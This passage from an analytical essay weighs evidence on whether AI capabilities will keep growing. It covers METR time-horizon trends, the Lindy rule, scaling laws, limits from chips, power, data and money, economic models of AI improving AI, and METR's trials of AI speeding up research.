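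The second model is harder to rule out, because it predicted a slowdown only from the middle of 2026. After both inflections, each of its two factors can at most double, so total ability can rise at most fourfold from its level in June 2026. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's, as in METR's original trend, they would have reached about six hours by then, which puts the ceiling at roughly 25 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is already about that high, and Kinniment and colleagues found horizons still doubling every 3.6 months. But they used new tasks, so the comparison is rough. Another doubling or two would be enough to rule the model out.

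People who expected faster growth have also been wrong. After the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra abandoned her January forecast and guessed over 100 hours for the end of 2026, nearly four times METR's November figure. She gave too much weight to one impressive model, as Ge and colleagues did to a handful of models from 2025.

METR's chart may stop being a useful measure while capabilities are still rising. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that the chart might soon be obsolete, because progress looks flat once models solve nearly every task in a test. Cotra also notes that very long projects are often collections of shorter ones. Once AI can consistently do 80-hour tasks, some agents might divide up a year's work for others to carry out, and the project's length would hardly matter. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project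 need a sense of the whole that written instructions don't capture.

Ge and colleagues were right that the data alone can't rule out either an exponential or a sigmoid trend, and the failure of one sigmoid fit doesn't show that the trend is exponential. Anyone who predicts a slowdown by a particular date therefore needs a reason other than the shape of the curve.

### Alexander's demand and the Lindy rule

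Scott Alexander makes this demand of sceptics in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay from May 2026. He accepts that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, but says this needn't happen at the moment somebody does the analysis. He ranks Ge and colleagues' paper first in a list of forecasts that predicted a slowdown too early. The others are official solar power forecasts, which repeatedly predicted that installations would level off, and United Nations projections that the fall in birth rates would slow.

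Alexander argues that sceptics who claim to understand what drives AI progress should present a model of it, including the growth of data centres and the speed of improvements in algorithms, and explain where existing models go wrong. He thinks those who treat AI as a black box should instead explain why they don't use the default forecast for a trend of unknown cause. He takes this default to be Lindy's Law, under which a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already.

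The rule follows from one assumption, that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Call its total life *T* and the time so far *t*. The fraction of its life that has passed, *t*/*T*, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend lasts at least *x* more years if *T* is at least *t* + *x*, which is the same as saying that the fraction is at most *t*/(*t* + *x*). Because every fraction is equally likely, the probability of this is

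*P*(lasts at least *x* more years) = *t* / (*t* + *x*)

Alexander dates the trend from 2019, so *t* is 7. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that it ends sooner. The chance that it lasts at least seven more years is one half, so its median remaining duration is seven years. The average under this formula is infinite, not seven years as Alexander says, because very long runs are likely enough to pull it up without limit.

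Whether the rise in capabilities will continue depends heavily on when it began. Neural networks started winning image-recognition contests in 2012, and the time horizons METR measures started growing faster around 2024.

| What counts as the trend | Years so far | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it ends within 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth since 2024 | 2 | 50% | 82% |
| The scaling era since 2019 | 7 | 22% | 56% |
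| Deep learning since 2012 | 14 | 13% | 39% |

Alexander acknowledges that people choose 2019 somewhat arbitrarily. He also says the rule predicts when a trend will change shape. The trend in time horizons changed shape around 2024, so by that standard the first row is the right one for the current pace. Someone who uses 2019 is asking about a looser trend, in which AI keeps improving quickly but not necessarily at the same rate.

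Even with Alexander's own date, the rule gives a 56% chance that the trend will end by 2035. That doesn't justify certainty that AI will keep improving until it is dangerous, or certainty that it won't. If horizons double every 3.6 months for just two more years, they will grow from 27 hours to about 2,700, well over a year of full-time work. If they double every seven months, as they used to, they will reach about 290 hours.

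It is also doubtful that we are observing the trend at a random moment, because people tend to notice a trend after it has become large, when it may be late in its life. The rule also leaves out known limits, so it would give a 100-year-old person an even chance of reaching 200.

One of Alexander's own examples shows the same weakness. The airspeed record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976, because existing engines had reached their limits and nobody wanted to pay for better ones. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 73 years by then, so the Lindy rule gave a 78% chance that records would keep rising for at least 20 more. One failure doesn't refute a rule about probabilities, but an engineer who knew about the engines and an economist who knew about the budgets could have made a better forecast. Alexander agrees, and recommends the rule only for people who don't trust such experts.

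His demand is therefore a fair one to make of anyone who says that AI will never reach a dangerous level, but it is much less of a problem for someone who says only that it may not. It applies equally to advocates, since one who is confident that the trend will last until 2035 also needs a model of what drives it.

### What the growth depends on

The main driver that people understand is scale. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as the model, its training data and its compute grow. (Compute is the amount of calculation used in training.) Such a relationship is a scaling law. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this version:

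error = 1.69 + 406 / *N*^0.34 + 411 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data. The 1.69 is the error that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, because nobody can perfectly predict the next word someone will write.

The returns to scale diminish steeply. If a company divides its compute optimally between model size (*N*) and training data (*D*), the removable part of the error falls in proportion to compute to the power of about −0.15. Ten times as much compute cuts that part by about 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times as much compute. Companies have kept up steady progress by increasing compute exponentially. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four to five times a year.

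Scaling laws predict a model's error, but nobody has a similar formula for predicting which abilities appear at a given level of error. A small drop in error might bring a new ability or none. The laws also leave out reasoning training and better algorithms. They do explain why slower growth in compute would be a good reason to expect slower growth in ability.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) turns this into a forecast with a simple proportion:

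future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

The paper uses OpenAI's past data and the company's projections of its compute spending up to 2030 to estimate how much the projected slowdown in compute growth would delay reaching longer horizons. The delays are larger for longer horizons and for higher reliability, because more of the progress towards them would come after compute growth has slowed.

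Suppose, for illustration, that compute has been doubling twice a year and horizons have been doubling three times a year. If compute slows to one doubling a year, horizons slow in proportion, to one and a half doublings. Going from 27 hours to a working month then takes 21 months instead of about 10, and going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes just over four years instead of two. So even a large cut in compute growth may postpone a dangerous level of capability by a few years without preventing it.

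The weak point is the assumption of a fixed proportion, under which algorithms improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly. That is reasonable if researchers need compute to test their ideas, but progress would slow less if they could learn more from small experiments, or if AI took over more of the research.

*METR Time Horizons* gives a separate reason for its prediction that growth would slow from about tenfold a year in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent growth came from reinforcement learning, which at first used a small share of companies' compute. A company can increase that share from 1% to 50% and get 50 times as much reinforcement learning without buying more chips, but it can only do this once. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, though the prediction also covers 2027. In a separate review of Anthropic that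 month, METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns, according to Mowshowitz.

### Chips, electricity, data and money

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that, despite limits on several inputs, a company could probably carry out a training run by 2030 with about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. That is close to what the existing trend required. Electricity and chips were the tightest limits. The estimate is now two years old, but the basic arithmetic behind each limit is easy to redo.

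AI has been getting more chips partly by taking them from other customers. Supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of available memory-chip capacity, according to the market researcher IDC, as reported by Android Authority in December 2026. Diverting the rest would only double AI's supply. Growth beyond that needs new factories, which take years to build, so memory may limit growth as early as 2027 or 2028. Companies can partly make up for this with chips that do more calculation per unit of memory, and with smaller or more efficient models.

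If training compute grows fourfold a year and chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, the power needed for training nearly triples annually. A training run that uses one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would grow to 23 gigawatts in three years and 67 in four. The United States uses somewhat under 500 gigawatts on average. No single site could supply this much power to a training run, so at that rate electricity becomes a serious limit around 2029 or 2030. Companies can build their own gas turbines, spread training over many sites or train for longer, but each option adds cost or delay.

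**Training data.** In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public text written by humans, and expected AI companies to use it all up sometime between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Under the scaling law above, four times the compute requires roughly twice the data. If compute quadruples each year, a model that follows this law from Qwen3's total would need all of the text in about three years, around 2028.

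Reinforcement learning already gives AI companies a partial substitute for more human text, because it needs checkable problems instead. It is much less useful for teaching AI to judge whether a research plan is promising or a negotiator is bluffing, because checking millions of such answers is impractical. A shortage of human data would therefore probably make AI's abilities more uneven before it stopped their growth. Alexander notes that researchers keep finding ways around supposed limits on data, and that nobody knows how long this will continue.

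Xinhua reported that Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter it announced in November 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. That is about $460 billion a year. Three more annual doublings would take it to $3.7 trillion by 2029, more than a tenth of the present US economy. Unless AI earns enough to pay for spending on that scale, spending growth will have to slow before the end of the decade.

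A loss of investor confidence could slow the rise sooner, but nobody can say when that might happen. Reuters reported in November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and that the Bank of England saw growing risks in borrowing for AI. Investors were still willing to put money in that month, when Anthropic raised about $81 billion by going public. If money did run short, each dollar would still buy more compute every year, and developers could do more with that compute as algorithms improved.

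Unlike the fitted sigmoids, these limits give a sceptic a reason to expect slower growth at roughly known dates, mostly between 2027 and 2030. They are much stronger grounds for predicting a slowdown than a halt, because compute that grows by half each year is still growing exponentially, and everything companies have already built remains available for research. A sceptic who relies on these limits would also have to argue that AI in 2030 will still be well short of dangerous, because several more years of progress at roughly the recent pace would come before the slowdown.

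The limits are a problem for advocates who simply extend METR's trend to 2035. A doubling time of 3.6 months means 27 doublings in eight years, and neither electricity nor money can support that unless algorithms improve much faster than they have so far. On this evidence, growth will most likely stay fast for another two or three years and then slow, but how capable AI will be when it slows is very uncertain.

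### Deliberate slowing

People may also choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and the company delayed it by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

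The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind "AI 2027", modelled the six-week delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the delay. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors have not stopped theirs. If every company had stopped all its research for six weeks, dangerous capabilities would presumably arrive about six weeks later. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons on any given date would then be about 23% shorter than without the pause.

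Deliberately slowing AI development, like banning it, belongs under premise 5, so it doesn't rebut the capability claim. But if AI companies stopped improving their models because better ones no longer earned back their cost, that would be a reason to doubt that AI will become dangerous. Aeroplanes stopped getting faster partly because customers wouldn't pay for more speed.

Slowing releases may also make the evidence harder to interpret. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and METR's November trend covers public models. If other companies also paused releases, the curve for public models would flatten while the most capable unreleased systems kept improving. Someone fitting a sigmoid in 2027 would also need data on unreleased models.

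## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Limits on chips, electricity and money would matter much less if AI systems could improve their own algorithms. The British statistician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965, when he imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

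Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good's argument implicitly requires the process to repeat. The first machine designs a better one, which designs a third, and so on. Good gave no reason to think that the improvements would stay large.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's idea into an argument with three premises:

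1. Human-level AI will exist within centuries.
2. If it does, AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades.
3. If that exists, AI at least as far above the best human as the best human is above a mouse will follow within decades.

Chalmers adds to each premise the condition that nothing prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Chalmers supports it with the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, and each machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent than itself. The 50th machine is then 117 times as intelligent as the original designers. But if each gain is half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the total gain never exceeds about 21%.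 Both series start with a 10% gain, so we can't tell from one case of an AI designing a better AI whether later gains will stay constant or shrink.

Chalmers thought that the gains might even grow. He noted that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing helped design the computer and most people design nothing comparable. But this is a single comparison within the human range, and Turing had the advantage of working before anyone had invented the computer.

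The thesis also faces the problem that intelligence has no unit. Chalmers avoids this by letting any ability stand in for intelligence, as long as having more of it brings a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems with still more, and the abilities we care about rise with it. Economists have since built models around one such quantity, the efficiency of AI software, which has units.

### Thorstad's objections

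David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary prediction and that its defenders have given little evidence for it. He also gives reasons to expect the opposite, including that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

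Defenders of the intelligence explosion can reply that chips kept improving because the number of researchers kept growing, and that AI would supply the extra researchers. Diminishing returns would end the acceleration only if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the AI workforce. Thorstad has shown that Good was unjustified in saying the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but the outcome depends on these two growth rates, which people can try to measure.

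Thorstad next objects that the part of a process that is hardest to improve ends up limiting the whole. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this in which training an AI requires two processes and AI can improve only one. If the two use equal amounts of compute, reducing one's compute use to zero only halves the total. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". It would resume if AI learned to improve the other process too.

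Slow experiments are another bottleneck. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that search for discoveries by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents chose better hypotheses, but each test took the same time for every agent. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed about 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were 100 times faster. Luuk assumed that intelligence can't shorten a test, so the simulation can't show whether it can. He also accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, so slow experiments are a better reason to doubt rapid progress in biology or manufacturing than to doubt an intelligence explosion.

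Thorstad adds that in chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. The significance of this depends on the units used to measure performance. In the Elo system for rating chess players, every 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of winning by ten. If a program's rating rises at a constant rate, its odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially.

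### How the returns to research work

The basic economic model assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

To double efficiency, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before, but twice as many researchers are available to do it. The time it takes changes by a factor of

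2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the last when *r* is above 1 and more time when *r* is below 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *r* | First three doublings, in months | Time to become 32 times as efficient | Time to become about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | 31 years | about 1,000 years |
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22 | 10 years | 53 years |
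| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | 4 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.9 | 12, 8.6, 6.2 | 2.9 years | 3.4 years |

The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up, but not how fast it starts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper co-written by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, estimates how large an AI workforce could be. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and an AI uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of human research. If AI becomes as good as human experts without costing more to run, those chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ.

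If this workforce cut the first doubling to one month, software would become 1,000 times as efficient in about four and a half years, even with *r* at 0.7. That is sooner than with *r* at 1.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, although progress would be slowing in the first case and accelerating in the second.

Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and that *r* is about 1.4, the average of estimates from three areas of AI research. Those estimates imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Most growth models don't allow this, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubles the pace, as in the table above, the same *r* means the speedup would take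 about 23 months. Software would also have to become nearly 4,000 times as efficient along the way, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible.

When *r* is above 1, the basic model predicts that efficiency will become infinite in a finite time. If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, this happens after about nine years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes such a prediction, and shows that it depends on the unrealistic assumption that the time each generation of AI takes to build the next shrinks towards zero. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. Even with a fixed delay, growth can be faster than exponential if each generation brings a larger gain than the last. Ord's argument therefore rules out infinite efficiency, but it doesn't rule out decades of progress in a few years.

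Ord also notes that a model of efficiency describes a "labour explosion", with a growing number of AI researchers who need not become more intelligent. He considers it a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence.

### Estimates of *r*

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate of *r* with published ones. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs, while Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied several areas of AI. Tom Davidson produced two other estimates, one with Daniel Eth and one with Tom Houlden.

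| Estimate | Central *r* | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Several measures of AI efficiency |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Eth and Davidson | none given | 1–4 | Several kinds of software |

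Every range includes values above 1, and most also include values below 1, though the ranges aren't all of the same kind. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models is the most relevant and the highest. As in their other estimates, they measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in the field, which is a crude substitute for measuring the work done inside AI companies.

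Growth in computing power may also have inflated the estimates. Some software improvements work much better on large models, so researchers may have credited algorithms with progress that also required more chips. In that case, *r* would be lower if companies stopped adding chips. Other omissions could make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and low-quality ideas from a huge workforce may rarely match one very good idea from a more intelligent AI.

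Tadepalli's figure depends heavily on the choice of data. It is the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, divided by the growth rate of research effort, 0.86. (These are logarithmic rates, so doubling every year would be 0.69.) The 0.92 combines four estimates, which individually would give *r* values of about 1.4, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.1.

The value of 0.1 comes from work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old AI designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers could explain a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Using only the 2.6 is probably too pessimistic, since companies already have enough chips to benefit from many of the changes that depend on scale. Still, the result shows that *r* could be far below 1 if most software progress needs growing compute.

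### Can more researchers replace experiments?

AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to conduct experiments. If every promising idea requires a large experiment, a million extra researchers may spend most of their time waiting for chips. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If *σ* is above 1, more researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are.

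For example, suppose that labour and compute start out equally important and a company multiplies its researchers by 100 without adding compute for experiments. If *σ* is 2, research output rises about 30-fold. If *σ* is 0.5, output doesn't quite double, and adding even more researchers would never make it double.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *σ* from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily replace compute. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable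 from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

The two estimates disagree because they use different prices for compute. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. The baseline version uses the price of a single calculation, which fell steeply, so companies appear to have switched from labour to something cheaper. The other version uses the price of an experiment near the size of the largest models. Those models grew so fast that this price rose faster than wages. On this measure, companies spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

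The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments and could badly distort the second estimate. The baseline estimate is also insecure, because it fell from above the crucial value of 1 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently.

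If *σ* is above 1, an explosion in their model requires *r* to be above 1, as before. If *σ* is below 1, it requires ideas to get so much easier to find as software improves that human researchers alone could cause one. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible. Whitfill has also explained that the analysis begins once an AI can fully replace human researchers, so it doesn't cover what happens before then.

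AI could relax the limit by learning more from small experiments. If researchers could reliably predict how an idea would work at full scale from a test a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu's result wouldn't change if that ratio stayed fixed, but it would if AI kept reducing the size of the test needed.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

The basic model treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to a few excellent ones. Tadepalli points out that it implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates efficiency from capability, and an explosion requires both of these conditions:

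*λη* > *β* (efficiency)

*λμ* > (1 − *σ*)*β* (capability)

The symbols describe what happens as the general level of AI technology, *A*, rises:

- *λ* is the percentage by which progress speeds up when research output rises by 1%. It is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some work.
- *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as *A* rises.
- *η* is the percentage gain in AI research output per unit of compute for each 1% rise in *A*.
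- *μ* is the percentage fall in the share of research tasks that only humans can do, for each 1% rise in *A*.
- *σ* measures how easily extra work on one research task can make up for too little work on another. In this model it lies between 0 and 1.

Both conditions are necessary. If only efficiency improves, the AI workforce grows, but human researchers slow it down because they still have to do the tasks it can't. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but a fixed number of AI researchers must cover them.

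Tadepalli's baseline value for *σ* is 0.61. At that value, if AI could do half of all research tasks, unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold. If AI could do 90%, the maximum would be about 370-fold. If *σ* were 0, the maximums would be twofold and tenfold. The strength of Thorstad's bottleneck objection therefore depends on how well work on other tasks can replace the last few human tasks.

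Each condition can also be written as a rate of return that must exceed 1. For efficiency, the rate is *λη*/*β*, which Tadepalli estimates at 1.07. For capability, it is *λμ*/((1 − *σ*)*β*), which he estimates at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. To get the capability figure, he combined METR's time horizons with data on how long research tasks take people, and calculated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work.

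Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that the 49% figure isn't the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out compute for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely, and AI with better research judgement than any human, which could make one more likely.

METR's chart of time horizons is poor evidence about whether an explosion will follow, because knowing exactly how fast time horizons are growing would remove almost none of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of that uncertainty.

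### How much a better model adds to research

Cunningham and colleagues, led by an economist at METR, approach the question without assuming full automation. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human labour. In their model, this happens when

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Their estimate of the return to research is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Progress therefore accelerates if each 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, which is an increase of roughly 15% per point.

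The best available evidence suggests that productivity rises by about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from a model of about the same period. A rise of 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough.

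That conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. If the return were 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, below the 9% estimate. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, so it could hide a recent increase. Gains of 4% a point for the first eight points and 14% for the last eight would give the same fourfold total, but put the latest models close to the original threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their estimates "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

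If the threshold is crossed, the acceleration might still be narrow or brief. AI could become much better at work with checkable answers, such as making code run faster, without getting better at most other things. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the lower branches. The robot speeds up the harvest until few apples are left within its reach. After that, only a taller robot would help much.

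### What would refute an explosion

The most useful measurement would be *r* with compute held fixed, meaning how much more efficient AI software becomes with each doubling of research effort when a company adds no chips. If good data from AI companies showed that *r* was clearly below 1, an explosion that relies on software alone would be impossible in Tadepalli's model. It would also be impossible in Cunningham and colleagues' model, unless each doubling of efficiency more than doubled research effort, perhaps because more capable AIs chose better research projects. Showing that researchers can't replace large experiments would weaken the case for such an explosion nearly as much.

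Companies could supply much of the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI, and also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

Even convincing evidence that *r* is below 1 would not refute the capability claim, because these models are about whether progress would accelerate without more chips. With an *r* below 1, software still improves under those conditions, but ever more slowly. In the table above, software with an *r* of 0.7 becomes 32 times as efficient in ten years. Companies will probably also keep adding chips, even if shortages of electricity and money slow them down.

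Suppose that AI does all the research, *r* is 0.7, and the compute for AI researchers and their experiments doubles every year. Research effort then grows with both compute and efficiency, and in the basic model efficiency settles at *r*/(1 − *r*) doublings a year, or about 2.3. If a shortage of experiments keeps research effort from growing faster than compute, efficiency doubles about 0.7 times a year. Efficiency grows exponentially in both cases, without an explosion, and either case could eventually produce dangerous AI unless efficiency reaches a ceiling first.

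## Evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research

Any forecast of AI improving AI has to start from how much AI contributes to research now. The cleanest test would be for an AI company to let half its researchers use AI, forbid the other half to, and compare the models each half built. No company is likely to accept the cost of that, but METR has run similar, smaller experiments with programmers.

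### Two trials with programmers

METR ran its first trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers of large open-source projects listed 246 jobs they needed to do, most of them an hour or two long, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The jobs took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

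METR assigned the jobs at random, so the AI group is unlikely to have received harder ones by chance. The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. These developers knew their own projects very well, so AI could help them less than it would help a newcomer, and the best models of the time had a time horizon of about an hour. The more lasting result is how badly the developers misjudged AI's effect. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when it had made them 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5.

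METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time on tasks (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged developers from taking part.

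For example, suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 80% of the time on three of them and none on the other seven. AI would save 24% of the total time, but METR would measure no saving if the developer kept those three tasks out of the trial.

Timing the work also became harder because some developers ran several AI agents at once or did something else while an agent was busy. METR is considering shorter experiments, better pay, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Assigning by developer would stop people from holding back particular tasks but would discourage even more of them from joining.

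In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median technical worker estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and made them 3 times as fast. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people, so both could be right, but the trial's participants overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5, which is a reason to discount the survey. If the respondents overestimated theirs by as much, AI really made them about twice as fast.

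Even a perfect trial of this kind would test only one part of a feedback loop, whether better AI makes people faster at their tasks. It couldn't show whether faster work leads to better AI, or whether that AI speeds people up by more than the previous one did.

### Counting code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the standard economic models Kwa tried imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree, and that condition is hard to meet, since an AI can easily write 300 lines where a person would have written 100.

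Writing code faster also speeds up only part of the work. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. Suppose coding takes up 40% of the time spent on a software project and nothing else gets faster. Coding eight times as fast would then raise output by only about 54%, and even instant coding would raise it by about 67%.

This is Thorstad's bottleneck objection applied to programming. Coding may matter more in AI research, where the time it takes sometimes limits which experiments researchers try. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. A bottleneck may also be temporary, since AI could take over code review too. Counts of merged code can't show where the delays are now, or whether the next generation of AI will remove them.

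### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) first measures how fast Anthropic's models have been improving, then tries to explain why the pace changed.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased models, which the team did not try themselves.

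The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
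| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic made progress at 1.9 times the old pace, or almost two years' worth in one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, while the second row of the table comes mostly from changing the assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The overall judgement also applies only to well-specified tasks, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

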